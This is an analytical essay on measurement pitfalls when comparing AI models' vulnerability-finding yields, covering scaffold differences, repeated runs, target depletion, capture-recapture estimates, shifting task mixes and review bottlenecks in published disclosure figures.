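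The same thing may have happened with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, its developer's replacement for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran both models in three scaffolds on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the number of tasks solved, with a second number where they repeated the run.

| Scaffold | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
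| Claude Code | 21, 23 | 24, 23 | +1.5 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 22 | 21, 20 | −1.5 |
| OpenCode | 19 | 27, 27 | +8 |

Each row compares an old model with its replacement in the same scaffold. Depending on the row, the new model is slightly better, slightly worse, or better by 18 percentage points (eight of the 45 tasks). Results from two runs of the same setup typically differ on about six tasks, so noise could easily explain the changes of 1.5 tasks. The eight-task gain is harder to attribute to noise, although V4-Flash had only one run in OpenCode. That gain may also be limited to the hardest tasks, because on the other 445 the new model's average scores in the three scaffolds were within two points of each other.

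### Studies that found small effects

METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, expected readers to doubt its simple scaffolds. It therefore compared them with scaffolds built by the models' own developers, testing Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. To account for chance, METR resampled its results many times. Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%. Codex may have been slightly worse than Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant.

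METR's test provides little evidence about interaction between model and scaffold, however, because the two models had no scaffold in common. In METR's preliminary results with the scaffolds exchanged, Opus 4.5 seems to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, which hints at an interaction.

Agents' Last Exam, a 2026 benchmark, also suggests that scaffolds have small effects. Liu and Han report that scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold. This comparison slightly overstates the models' relative effect, because the range of twelve scores tends to be wider than the range of five. Models still mattered more after correcting for this, though the ratio of the two ranges falls from 3.4 to about 2.5 if both sets of scores follow a bell curve.

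Liu and Han's own results mostly support the same conclusion. Across seven models, no scaffold was consistently best. In the typical comparison, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of the 45 hard tasks, the same share as rerunning an identical setup, while changing the model altered 26%.

### Why the studies disagree

Chance explains part of it. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which scores from ten reruns of an unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. The 4.9-point range in Agents' Last Exam, which comes mostly from single runs, could therefore be entirely noise. Noise also inflates the large figures. Starace's 28 points is the largest of ten gaps, each between the best and worst of three scaffolds, and such a gap would be above zero even if the scaffolds were identical. Still, chance alone is unlikely to produce a 28-point gap when each score is based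 on 86 questions with up to three attempts at each.

Small studies also miss real differences. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference between two scaffolds only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a 5-point difference four times out of five.

The choice of models matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks, twice each, and found that the scaffold accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model. But they chose models within one point of each other on a coding leaderboard, so the model was unlikely to matter much. They also built their simplest scaffold without retries or checks, which widened the differences between scaffolds. They restrict their claim to models of similar ability, so it doesn't cover a company that replaces last year's model with a much better one.

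Zhang and colleagues also report that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, or one solved task in 200 attempts.

Some scaffold effects come from technical faults. One scaffold that Liu and Han mention scored 19.1% on a benchmark when minimally connected to it and 73.4% when fully connected. In their own runs with Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. That happened in 34 runs, and 33 of them failed. A fault like this can look like a difference between models. A replacement model that wrote shorter responses would avoid the limit and score higher, even if it were no better at programming.

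The studies are therefore less contradictory than they look. Mature, general-purpose scaffolds seem to give similar scores for most models on familiar bug-fixing tasks. Large effects appear when one scaffold is much simpler than the other, specialised for a different kind of model, or badly connected. A vulnerability pipeline is usually specialised, so its scaffold probably matters more than METR's results suggest.

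### A twelvefold increase without a new model

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two scaffolds for vulnerability discovery. In the standard method, separate copies of the model each search an assigned part of the code. In the alternative, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on whether each finding was new and valid.

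| Mythos Preview | Separate agents | Coordinated agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 21 | 266 | 12.7 |
| Tokens | 6.5 million | 27 million | 4.2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 | 3.0 |

The ratio of 12.7 is about the same as the ratio between the two Firefox searches, but it compares two columns that use the same model. A change in how agents work together, a bigger budget and a freer choice of targets were enough to produce it.

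Most of the increase comes from searching more code and using more tokens, rather than from better coordination. Anthropic had limited the separate agents to each project's core directories, and about half of the 266 vulnerabilities were elsewhere. Within the core directories, the coordinated agents found roughly 133, about six times as many as the separate agents, using up to four times the tokens. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability there. The coordinated agents also missed 9 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the separate agents had found, so an organisation that switched methods would lose some findings.

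Anthropic also ran the experiment with Opus 4.8, whose coordinated agents found 41 vulnerabilities. A LessWrong post about the study, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, reports that the separate agents found 14.

| | Separate agents | Coordinated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 14 | 41 |
| Mythos Preview | 21 | 266 |
| Ratio between models | 1.5 | 6.5 |

The interaction here is very large. Mythos Preview found 1.5 times as many as Opus 4.8 when the agents worked separately, but more than six times as many when they coordinated. This may be partly because the separate agents had a limited area to search, which left a better model less room to show its advantage. The two groups of coordinated agents may also have used different numbers of tokens. Even so, an organisation that tested both models only with separate agents could not have predicted the sixfold difference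 from coordinated agents.

### Scaffolds that keep changing

A comparison also needs the scaffold to stay the same between the two measurements, but production scaffolds rarely do. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, studied five open-source coding scaffolds and found that they averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. An organisation with automatic updates could go through dozens of versions between two models. In one example session, the scaffold Qwen Code updated itself without user action.

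To measure the effect, Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with one fixed model on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks. The share of tasks solved didn't improve significantly, while token use nearly doubled. Some early versions did better than later ones, and users often blame the model for this kind of decline after an update. Every change that the researchers identified as the cause of a decline had passed the project's automated checks.

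The extra tokens can distort a comparison between models even when the success rate per run stays the same. In the earlier example, a hundred runs that each have a 1% chance of finding a given flaw have a 63% chance together. If an update doubles the tokens per run, the same budget covers only 50 runs, and the probability falls to about 39%. A new model introduced in the same month would have to be considerably better just to maintain the same yield.

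The risk also depends on which part of the scaffold changes. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that scores fell most often after changes to the code that communicates with the model and the code that decides what stays in its context. Changes to security features and extensions were mostly harmless. Engineers who adapt a scaffold to a new model often have to change those two parts that communicate with the model and manage its context.

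Keeping the same version of the scaffold solves most, but not all, of this problem. The software fault in Starace's study began when Anthropic's service returned an error code that Anthropic's own published software couldn't read. More than 300 runs failed, all with Claude models, because the fault was on the provider's side. A model swap can change the provider, or at least the service that runs the model, so it can introduce similar faults even if the organisation's own code stays the same.

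### One model in several jobs

When the model also ranks the files to search and does the first filtering of the reports, as in Anthropic's pipeline, swapping the model changes those steps as well as the search itself. The same was true of the coordinated agents in Anthropic's later study.

The gains multiply. In this invented example, the code contains 1,000 flaws and the budget covers only the highest-ranked files.

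| Job | Old model | New model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws in the files it ranks highest | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
| Share of those flaws it finds | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Share of real findings it keeps when filtering | 60% | 80% | 1.33 |
| Flaws passed to human reviewers | 48 | 120 | 2.5 |

The yield rises by a factor of 2.5, but the new model is only 1.5 times as good at finding flaws in the code it examines. A benchmark of vulnerability discovery would probably show a gain closer to a factor of 1.5.

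Changes in how the model does these jobs can also offset each other. A new model that finds more flaws but filters them more strictly could leave the yield unchanged, and someone who saw only the final count would conclude that the upgrade had done nothing. This is plausible, since XBOW found that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6 at finding vulnerabilities but slightly worse at judging which scripts were safe to run.

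Another drawback of using one model to search and to review is that the reviewer may share the searcher's mistakes. Anthropic found that copies of a model often behave alike. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave the same name to a new branch of their code. If a model wrongly flags a code pattern as dangerous, a second copy is likely to do the same, and the false report passes review. Swapping the model then changes the false reports as well as the real ones, so human reviewers may receive a different mix even if the total is the same.

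### Which way the bias runs

Engineers tune a scaffold to the model they have. They write prompts that correct its habits, add checks for its usual mistakes and remove tools that it handles badly. By the time a new model arrives, the old one is running close to its best and the new one isn't. If each model falls short of its best by some amount in this scaffold, then:

measured gain = gain at each model's best − (new model's shortfall − old model's shortfall)

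The new model's shortfall is usually larger, so the comparison usually understates how much better the new model could be. The specialised agents in *AstaBench* are the clearest case. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) reach the same conclusion from these agents. They also tested their own specialised scaffold for searching scientific papers on three models separately. Model developers can add to the problem by training models on recordings of one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which such models lost as much as 29 points when researchers moved them to another scaffold.

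Features that helped an older model can also make a newer one perform worse. Hu and colleagues tested a feature that shortens the record of earlier steps, which is useful when a model can't take in much text at once. With two of the strongest models in their study, it lowered scores on a program-writing benchmark by 4.9 and 3.9 points. A team that added such a feature for an older model and left it in place would be limiting the replacement's performance.

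An unchanged general-purpose scaffold may understate a new model's gains only slightly. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, and it came within one task of its usual results on the 45 hard tasks, so age alone doesn't seem to make a scaffold unsuitable.

An unchanged scaffold can sometimes overstate the gain instead. This happens if the scaffold never suited the old model, because the old score is then too low. It also happens if the new model's developer trained it for the kind of loop the scaffold uses, because the model then gains more there than elsewhere, as GPT-5 may have done in ReAct.

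Mozilla had tuned its pipeline with Opus 4.6, so comparing the two models in it would probably have understated what Mythos Preview could do.

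## Targets and search effort

Keeping the scaffold the same doesn't control which code a model searches or how many tries it gets. In the formula for yield, the code determines D, the number of flaws available to find, and more tries raise p, the chance of finding each one. Organisations often change both the code and the number of tries when they swap models, and either change can badly distort the measured gain.

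### How many flaws n runs find

The earlier formula for repeated runs, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, covers a single flaw. Some flaws are much easier to find than others, so let pᵢ be the chance that one run finds flaw number i. If the runs are independent, the expected number of different flaws that n runs find is

E(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

The term (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ is the chance that every run misses flaw i. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one run finds the flaw, and the sum adds these chances over all the flaws in the code.

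A hypothetical codebase has 60 easy flaws and 40 hard ones. In one run, the old model finds each easy flaw with probability 0.5 and each hard one with probability 0.02. For the new model, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3.

| Search (invented numbers) | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, one run | 30 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| New model, one run | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| Old model, five runs | 58.1 | 3.8 | 62 |
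| New model, five runs | 60 | 33.3 | 93.3 |
| New model, one run after maintainers fix the old model's first 30.8 finds | 27 | 11.8 | 38.8 |
| Old model, one more run after the same fixes | 15 | 0.8 | 15.8 |

On untouched code, the new model finds 2.1 times as many flaws as the old one. This ratio averages its gains on easy flaws, where it finds 1.8 times as many, and hard flaws, where it finds 15 times as many. The ratio would be near 1.8 on code full of easy flaws and closer to 15 on code that people have already audited heavily. Two organisations could therefore measure the same model swap carefully and report gains that differ by a factor of eight.

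Five runs of the old model find 62 flaws, about as many as the 66 that a single run of the new one finds. But the 62 include only about 4 hard flaws, while the 66 include 12. The old model would need 18 runs to find 12 hard flaws.

An organisation that ran the old model once in a trial and then gave the new model five runs would see a ratio of 3.0 and overstate the gain. Equal numbers of runs remove that bias, but they still don't give one correct ratio. It's 2.1 with one run each, 1.5 with five and 1.06 with a hundred, because either model finds nearly everything if it tries often enough. (In real code, some flaws probably have a pᵢ of zero for one of the models, and then no number of runs closes the gap.)

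The ratio changes again when both models have the same budget. On ExploitBench, a Mythos Preview run cost four times as much as a GPT-5.5 run. At that price difference, one run of the new model in the example would cost as much as four runs of the old one, which find 59 flaws, so the ratio would be only 1.1.

Extra money also doesn't always buy more tries at the same flaws. Carlini and colleagues pointed each copy of the model at a different file, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. So although they ran the model a thousand times on OpenBSD, which produced several dozen findings besides the most critical one, many flaws may have had only one or two chances of being found. The same goes for the several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which cost roughly $10,000. An organisation that doubles such a budget can search the same files again, which raises n, or search new files, which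 raises D. In the example, a second run of the old model over the same code adds about half as many flaws as the first. The return from new files depends on how many flaws they contain, which nobody knows beforehand.

### Depletion

If, before the new model starts, maintainers fix the 30.8 flaws the old model found, 30 easy flaws and 39.2 hard ones remain. The new model then finds 38.8, only 1.3 times the old model's total, although it's as capable as before.

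Correcting for the number of flaws left raises the ratio, but not to 2.1. About 69% of the flaws remain, so dividing the unrounded ratio of 1.26 by 0.69 gives 1.8. The result is still too low because the old model removed mostly easy flaws and left the hard ones.

A better check is to run the old model again on the fixed code, where it finds 15.8 more. The new model finds 38.8, 2.5 times as many. Depletion therefore lowers the measured gain when only the new model searches what is left, but raises it when both models do.

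The common claim that a new model found flaws "its predecessor missed" overstates the improvement, because some of the finds come from the extra run. In the example, the old model's first run missed all 38.8 flaws that the new model found, but a second run would have found 15.8 flaws in the same code.

After twenty runs of the old model and the fixes that follow, only about 27 hard flaws are left. One run of the new model finds 8 of them, while another run of the old model would find about 0.5, so the new model is much better even though 8 looks like a poor result. Such depletion may explain why Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability in curl. Epoch AI took that result to mean that earlier tools had already found everything Mythos Preview would have found. Even if they had, the new model could still be better in a single run. Depletion may also help explain GPT-6 Cyber's lower count in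 Firefox.

A target can be depleted even if its known flaws haven't been fixed. The new model may report one of them again, but reviewers will discard the report as a duplicate, so the count of new findings falls just as it would after a fix.

Developers keep introducing flaws in new code, so a browser never runs out of them, but the backlog of old flaws shrinks because each can be discovered only once. Lbath and colleagues found that reports of severe bugs that had survived a decade or more in widely used code were several times more common in 2026 than before. Part of the 2026 surge therefore came from this backlog, and a better model in 2027 could find fewer bugs in the same projects simply because less of the backlog is left.

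A pipeline can also switch from the backlog to new code. Mozilla planned to scan each change to Firefox as it enters the codebase, and expected this to work at least as well as scanning whole files. The number of flaws that developers add each month then limits the monthly yield. If the old model already catches 70% of them, a new model that catches all of them would raise the yield by only 43%.

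Fixing one flaw may also make its neighbours easier to find. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on files that contained one, three, five or nine flaws, and found that models tend to stop after reporting a few. On C code, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws in files with one flaw and 39% in files with nine. The smaller Qwen2.5-32B fell from 70% to 15%. The formula above assumes that pᵢ doesn't depend on the other flaws, so it's only approximate for models like these. The density of flaws can also change the ratio between two models. Here the larger model's detection rate was 1.3 times the smaller one's on files with one flaw and 2.6 times on files with nine. These are older models, and an agent that can run code for hours may be less likely to stop early.

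### Where organisations choose to look

Organisations rarely choose targets at random and tend to start where success is likely or the setup is convenient. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory-handling flaws partly because crash detectors can verify them and partly because the team had long experience with them. Anthropic's earlier Firefox search began in the JavaScript engine, which was easy to isolate. These choices are sensible, but they make the first results a poor baseline for anything else.

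Suppose a team tests the old model on fragile code and, a year later, tests the new model on much better defended code. With the probabilities from the example, one run of the old model finds 50 of 100 easy flaws and one run of the new model finds 30 of 100 hard ones, so the new model looks 40% worse. Moving to harder code as models improve understates the gain and can hide it completely.

Teams don't always start with the easiest targets. Mozilla looked for sandbox escapes first and only later searched many files in parallel. If the later files were easier, the change in targets would have made the newer model look better than it was. But sandbox escapes may have been plentiful because fuzzers had missed them, in which case the change would have made the newer model look worse than it was. We would need to know why the team chose its target to tell which way the comparison is biased.

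Early success usually leads an organisation to search more code, and the resulting bias depends on whether people compare totals or rates. In another invented example, the 100 top-ranked files contain 60 flaws, and the next 900 files contain another 60. The old model searches the top 100 files and finds 30% of their flaws, or 18. The new model does well in a pilot, so the organisation lets it search all 1,000 files, where it finds 60% of the 120 flaws, or 72.

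The new model is twice as good at finding any given flaw. It found four times as many flaws in total, which overstates the gain. It found 0.072 flaws per file, against the old model's 0.18, and this rate, 0.4 times the old one, makes it look worse. Dividing by the number of files fails to correct for a larger search when the organisation searched the most promising files first, as Anthropic's pipeline does.

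Most readers see the total, and scope usually grows at about the time a better model arrives. Published totals therefore probably overstate the gain from widening scope more often than they understate it.

### Estimating what both searches missed

Most of these problems would be easier to handle if people knew how many flaws the code contained. Biologists have a similar problem with animals they can't count one by one, so they developed a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then later make a second catch and count how many have marks. If they marked 100 fish, and 20 of the 80 in the second catch have marks, the first catch included about a quarter of the fish in the lake, so the lake holds about 400.

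In general, if the two catches contain A and B animals, and m animals are in both, the estimated population is

N = A × B / m

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, calls this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate and cites earlier research that used the method to judge how complete a language-model security audit was.

Two searches of the same code can stand in for the two catches. The share of the old model's finds that the new model also finds, m / A, estimates the new model's chance of finding a flaw. In the same way, m / B estimates the old model's chance. XBOW's 70% and 23% are shares of this kind, so

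p₂ / p₁ = (m / A) / (m / B) = 0.70 / 0.23 ≈ 3

The overlap m cancels, leaving B / A, the ratio of the two totals. The ratio therefore needs weaker assumptions than the estimates of 70% and 23%. If both lists come from one run on the same targets, B / A estimates the ratio of the models' average detection rates even if some flaws are much easier to find than others.

The individual rates do depend on equal catchability, meaning that all flaws are equally easy to find. In the worked example, the two models' single runs have about 27 flaws in common. Capture-recapture would put the new model's detection rate at 88% and the old one's at 41%, when the true averages are 66% and 31%, though the ratio would still be correct at 2.1. It would also estimate 75 flaws instead of 100. Theodoro notes that the method tends to undercount a population when some members are harder to catch.

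Real flaws probably vary even more than that. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Snyk's commercial scanner, which analyzes code without running it. Across 17 types of flaw, the model reported all of the scanner's findings for ten types, none for four, and 8%, 50% and 60% for the other three. The exact percentages don't mean much, because some types may include only a few examples and the scanner's findings aren't a perfect list of real flaws. But if two models both miss an entire type of flaw, comparing their lists can't reveal it.

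### When the two lists depend on each other

Capture-recapture also assumes that the lists are independent. Two language models may well find and miss the same flaws, which increases the overlap between their lists and makes the method underestimate how many flaws the code has.

Theodoro's experiments show how hard this is to detect. In them, several logs of AI agents' actions each miss some actions, and the aim is to estimate how many are missing from all of the logs. A separate ledger provided the true total, so Theodoro could check how often the 95% interval contained it. When three logs lost records independently, it did about 95% of the time. When the other logs were a fifth more likely to lose records of actions that one log couldn't capture, this fell to 19%. The intervals were barely wider, so nothing in the output showed that anything was wrong.

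In a separate experiment on a live system, Theodoro repeatedly shut down the software that carried two of the logs, so both lost records at the same time. Those two logs alone gave an interval that contained the true total in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, the state of the system at the end, raised this to 269. (Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs because of faults. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%.)

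Two similar models searching the same code may miss the same flaws, much as the two logs failed together. Flaws found by fuzzing or human reviewers would probably make a better second list than another model's flaws because, like the end-state record, they come from a more independent source. However, they would have to come from the same code, and people have usually fixed the older ones by the time a new model arrives.

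Matching is another difficulty, because bug reports have no exact identifier and reviewers have to decide when two of them describe the same flaw. If reviewers count one flaw as two, the overlap is too small and the estimated number of flaws is too large. In one of Theodoro's test environments, matching records by what the action did, instead of by an exact identifier, reduced the share of intervals that contained the true value from 95% to 40%.

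### One run or several

XBOW's ratio of three depends on both percentages coming from the same two lists. De Moor and Ziegler write that each setup found its share "in a single run", but add that the agent gets several tries at a target in real penetration tests. So the list each model had to match may have come from one run of the other model or from several.

If each list came from several runs, the overlaps in the two percentages differ, so they no longer cancel. In the worked example, one run of the new model finds 86% of the flaws on a list from five runs of the old one, while one run of the old model finds 33% of those on a list from five runs of the new one. Their ratio is 2.6, but the correct ratio for single runs is 2.1. XBOW's factor of three could be too high for the same reason.

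The smaller rise in XBOW's count of hacked targets may still be consistent with a factor of three. One flaw is enough to hack a target, so the earlier formula applies with flaws in place of runs. If the agent finds each of a target's k flaws with probability p, its chance of hacking the target is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With probabilities of 23% and 70%, the ratio between the models is 3.0 for targets with one flaw, 2.2 with two and 1.8 with three. If a typical target has two or three flaws, that would explain "nearly twice". This calculation treats the flaws as independent and assumes that XBOW's overlap figures describe similar targets, which its account doesn't establish.

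The GPT-5 run on live targets also came a week after the first run. If site owners had by then fixed some of the flaws found in the first run, GPT-5 had fewer left to find, and the near-doubling slightly understates its advantage.

### The same problem in AI research

People also choose new work for new models outside vulnerability pipelines. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers the coding agents that its researchers use. OpenAI's estimates of how often those agents finish a task without human help roughly doubled in seven months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

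| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% | 2.0 |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7 |

The tasks are real, and the agents had newer models by October. But OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the figures don't isolate capability. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise.

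The mix of tasks could greatly affect the overall success rate because agents do much better at some kinds of task than others. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring went from none of the tasks to 39% of them, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46% with no improvement in the agents.

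The real mix is much more varied, and OpenAI doesn't limit those two success rates to tasks of two to four hours. But the mix did move partly in this direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier report from September, found that monitoring was one of the uses that grew most noticeably between January and August.

The same report also describes researchers increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which should lower success rates. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person corrects for length, but a three-hour task with a vague goal can be much harder than one with a clear goal. The shift in tasks could therefore make the agents' improvement look larger or smaller than it was.

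The tools also changed. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, reached $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September. It had been just over $600 in mid-August. OpenAI says several factors may explain the increase, including more activity, more expensive models and changes to the scaffolds. Some of the additional spending may have gone into more attempts or longer runs on each task, which would raise the success rate, just as extra runs turn up more flaws in a search. Neither account gives the spending per task.

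Grading is harder to assess. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones. If 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. OpenAI used an updated method for the November comparison. If it applied that method to the March tasks too, the two months were at least graded consistently, but their results can't be added to the series in the September report.

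People's behaviour also affects how many tasks count as successes without help. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. By October, according to The Rundown AI, more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of four or more agents running at once. Someone supervising four agents has less time to step in. Some tasks that would have succeeded with help would then succeed without it, and others would fail, so the published rate could rise or fall even if the model did not change.

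Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that AI is improving much more slowly than prominent forecasts predict. Naam finds that the length of task the company's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Benchmarks tend to favour tasks with clear-cut answers, so Naam has good reason to want evidence from real work. But this growth rate has the same weakness as the doubling since March. If researchers gave the agents harder tasks as the models improved, the agents' capability grew faster than their success rate.

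OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing both months' success rates for each type of task. Readers could then calculate October's overall rate using March's mix of tasks, although they'd still have to account for the changes in tools and spending.

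## Review effort and reporting thresholds

The published number of findings depends on how many of the model's candidates people have time to check (the share v in the formula for yield) and which ones they agree to count (the share r). Either share can rise in the month of a model swap for reasons unrelated to the new model. Anthropic's scan of open-source software is a good case to study because Anthropic publishes figures for each stage.

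### From 23,019 candidates to 1,094

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of May 2026 describes a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. The model produced 23,019 candidates and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. By May 22, six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those rated high or critical.

| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | Number | Share of the row above |
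|---|---|---|
| All | 6,202 | |
| Assessed | 1,752 | 28% |
| Real | 1,587 | 91% |
| Real, and high or critical according to the assessors | 1,094 | 69% |

Of the assessed candidates, 165 were false reports and another 493 were real but less serious than the model had rated them. Overstated severity was therefore a more common problem than false reports.

Of the 1,752 candidates assessed, 1,094 (62.4%) were confirmed. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 candidates and concluded that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. This assumes that the 4,450 unassessed candidates would be confirmed at the same rate.

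Reviewing only the candidates that look most serious can overstate how many of a model's reported flaws are real. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. If doctors order biopsies mainly for patients who already look ill, the share of biopsies that find disease will be higher than the rate of disease among the other patients who took the same screening test. Suppose a model reports 1,000 candidate flaws, and 80% of the 200 that look most serious are real, as are 20% of the other 800. Reviewers who check only the 200 will confirm 160. Applying their 80% rate to the whole list gives an estimate of 800 real flaws, when there are only 320.

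Anthropic put the serious-looking candidates first. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates of all severities by the same date. That leaves about 150 reviews for the 16,817 candidates the model rated medium or low, or roughly 1% of them, compared with 28% of those it rated higher. Echo, a software supply chain company that compiled the figures, warned that the reviewed candidates were unlikely to be a random sample. The projection of 3,900 covers only the higher-rated group, so its accuracy depends on the order of review within that group, which Anthropic's update doesn't explain.

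Although the order is unknown, the total must be between 1,094, if none of the 4,450 unassessed candidates were both real and serious, and 5,544, if all of them were.

| Share of the 4,450 that are real and serious | Total |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,094 |
| 31%, half the rate among assessed candidates | 2,483 |
| 62%, the same rate | 3,873 |
| 100% | 5,544 |

These bounds depend only on the assessors having judged the 1,752 candidates correctly. Both extremes are very unlikely. The range narrows if we assume that reviewers started with the most promising candidates, because the rate for the rest should then be no higher than 62%. That would make "nearly 3,900" the top of the range instead of the middle.

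A random sample would have helped far more. If Anthropic had drawn the 1,752 at random from the 6,202, the 95% interval would have been about 3,750 to 4,000. The sample was large enough, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from not knowing how Anthropic chose it.

### The ledger since May

Anthropic keeps a public dashboard for the scan, with a ledger of individual findings. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserved its text from May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects. Help Net Security mistakenly gives 281 as the number of projects scanned. The dashboard's current version (Anthropic, 2026) gives figures for November 2.

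| All severities | May 22 | November 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 1.6 |
| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 | 3.4 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 3.5 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3.2 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 6.5 |

Confirmed findings grew more than twice as fast as candidates. The number of candidates rose by a factor of 1.65, the share that firms had reviewed rose from 8% to 17%, and the share of reviewed candidates that were real hardly changed. Review therefore contributed more to the growth in confirmed findings than the models did. The number of patches grew fastest, simply because maintainers had had more time.

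When there are more candidates than people can check, the number of confirmed findings is

confirmed = min(C, R) × s

where C is the number of candidates, R is the number that reviewers can check in the period, and s is the share of checked candidates that are real. Suppose reviewers can check 1,000 candidates a quarter. The old model produces 1,000 and the new one 4,000, and 60% are real in both cases. Reviewers confirm 600 with either model, so the total completely hides a fourfold gain. If they can recognise the best quarter of the new model's list, and 90% of those are real, they confirm 900. An outsider would see a better confirmation rate and conclude that the new model is more accurate, when the reviewers only had more to choose from.

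Anthropic is in this position. Between the two dates, its list grew by about 91 candidates a day while outside firms reviewed about 27 a day. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step".

The later reviews weaken the worry that the early reviews behind the May projection had used up all the good candidates. If they had, the share of candidates that were real should have fallen. Subtracting the May figures from the November ones leaves 4,476 newly reviewed candidates, of which 4,283 (96%) were real. The test is imperfect because the November figures include other Claude models, and reviewers may still have been picking the best candidates from a growing list.

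"Real" is also defined broadly. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the rate includes duplicates and findings that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker can't reach the affected code. According to the same page, three totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, fell between October and November because Anthropic discovered that many reported findings duplicated its own earlier ones and stopped counting the duplicates.

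### VulnCheck's audits

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has audited the ledger more than once. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he estimated in June that at the pace so far Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through all 23,019 candidates, or about 2.2 years for those still unreported. Both estimates assume that no new candidates arrive, but thousands did.

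Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the ledger again after its August 26 update, when it had 2,736 entries. Maintainers had fixed 202 of them, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Garrity argues that because withdrawals outnumber fixes, there is reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real.

This argument is weak. Anthropic also withdraws an entry if it duplicates a known issue, or if editing the details creates a new entry for the finding. Withdrawn entries make up 9% of the ledger, so even if all of them were false reports, that would be about what a 91.4% rate implies. The number of fixes is low mostly because fixing takes a long time.

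Garrity's criticism of Anthropic's bookkeeping is stronger. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings when its ledger showed 202, and two lists on the same site gave different totals for the project's CVEs, 70 and 82. In 18 cases, maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. VulnCheck sells an alternative to AI developers' own records, so it has a commercial interest in showing that those records are unreliable, but the conflicting numbers were public and anyone could compare them.

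### The maintainers' time

The people who receive the reports have limited time too. Anthropic writes that some open-source maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed longer to design patches, and that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes a mid-May meeting where dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers discussed the flaws Project Glasswing was finding, which the company was also struggling to fix fast enough.

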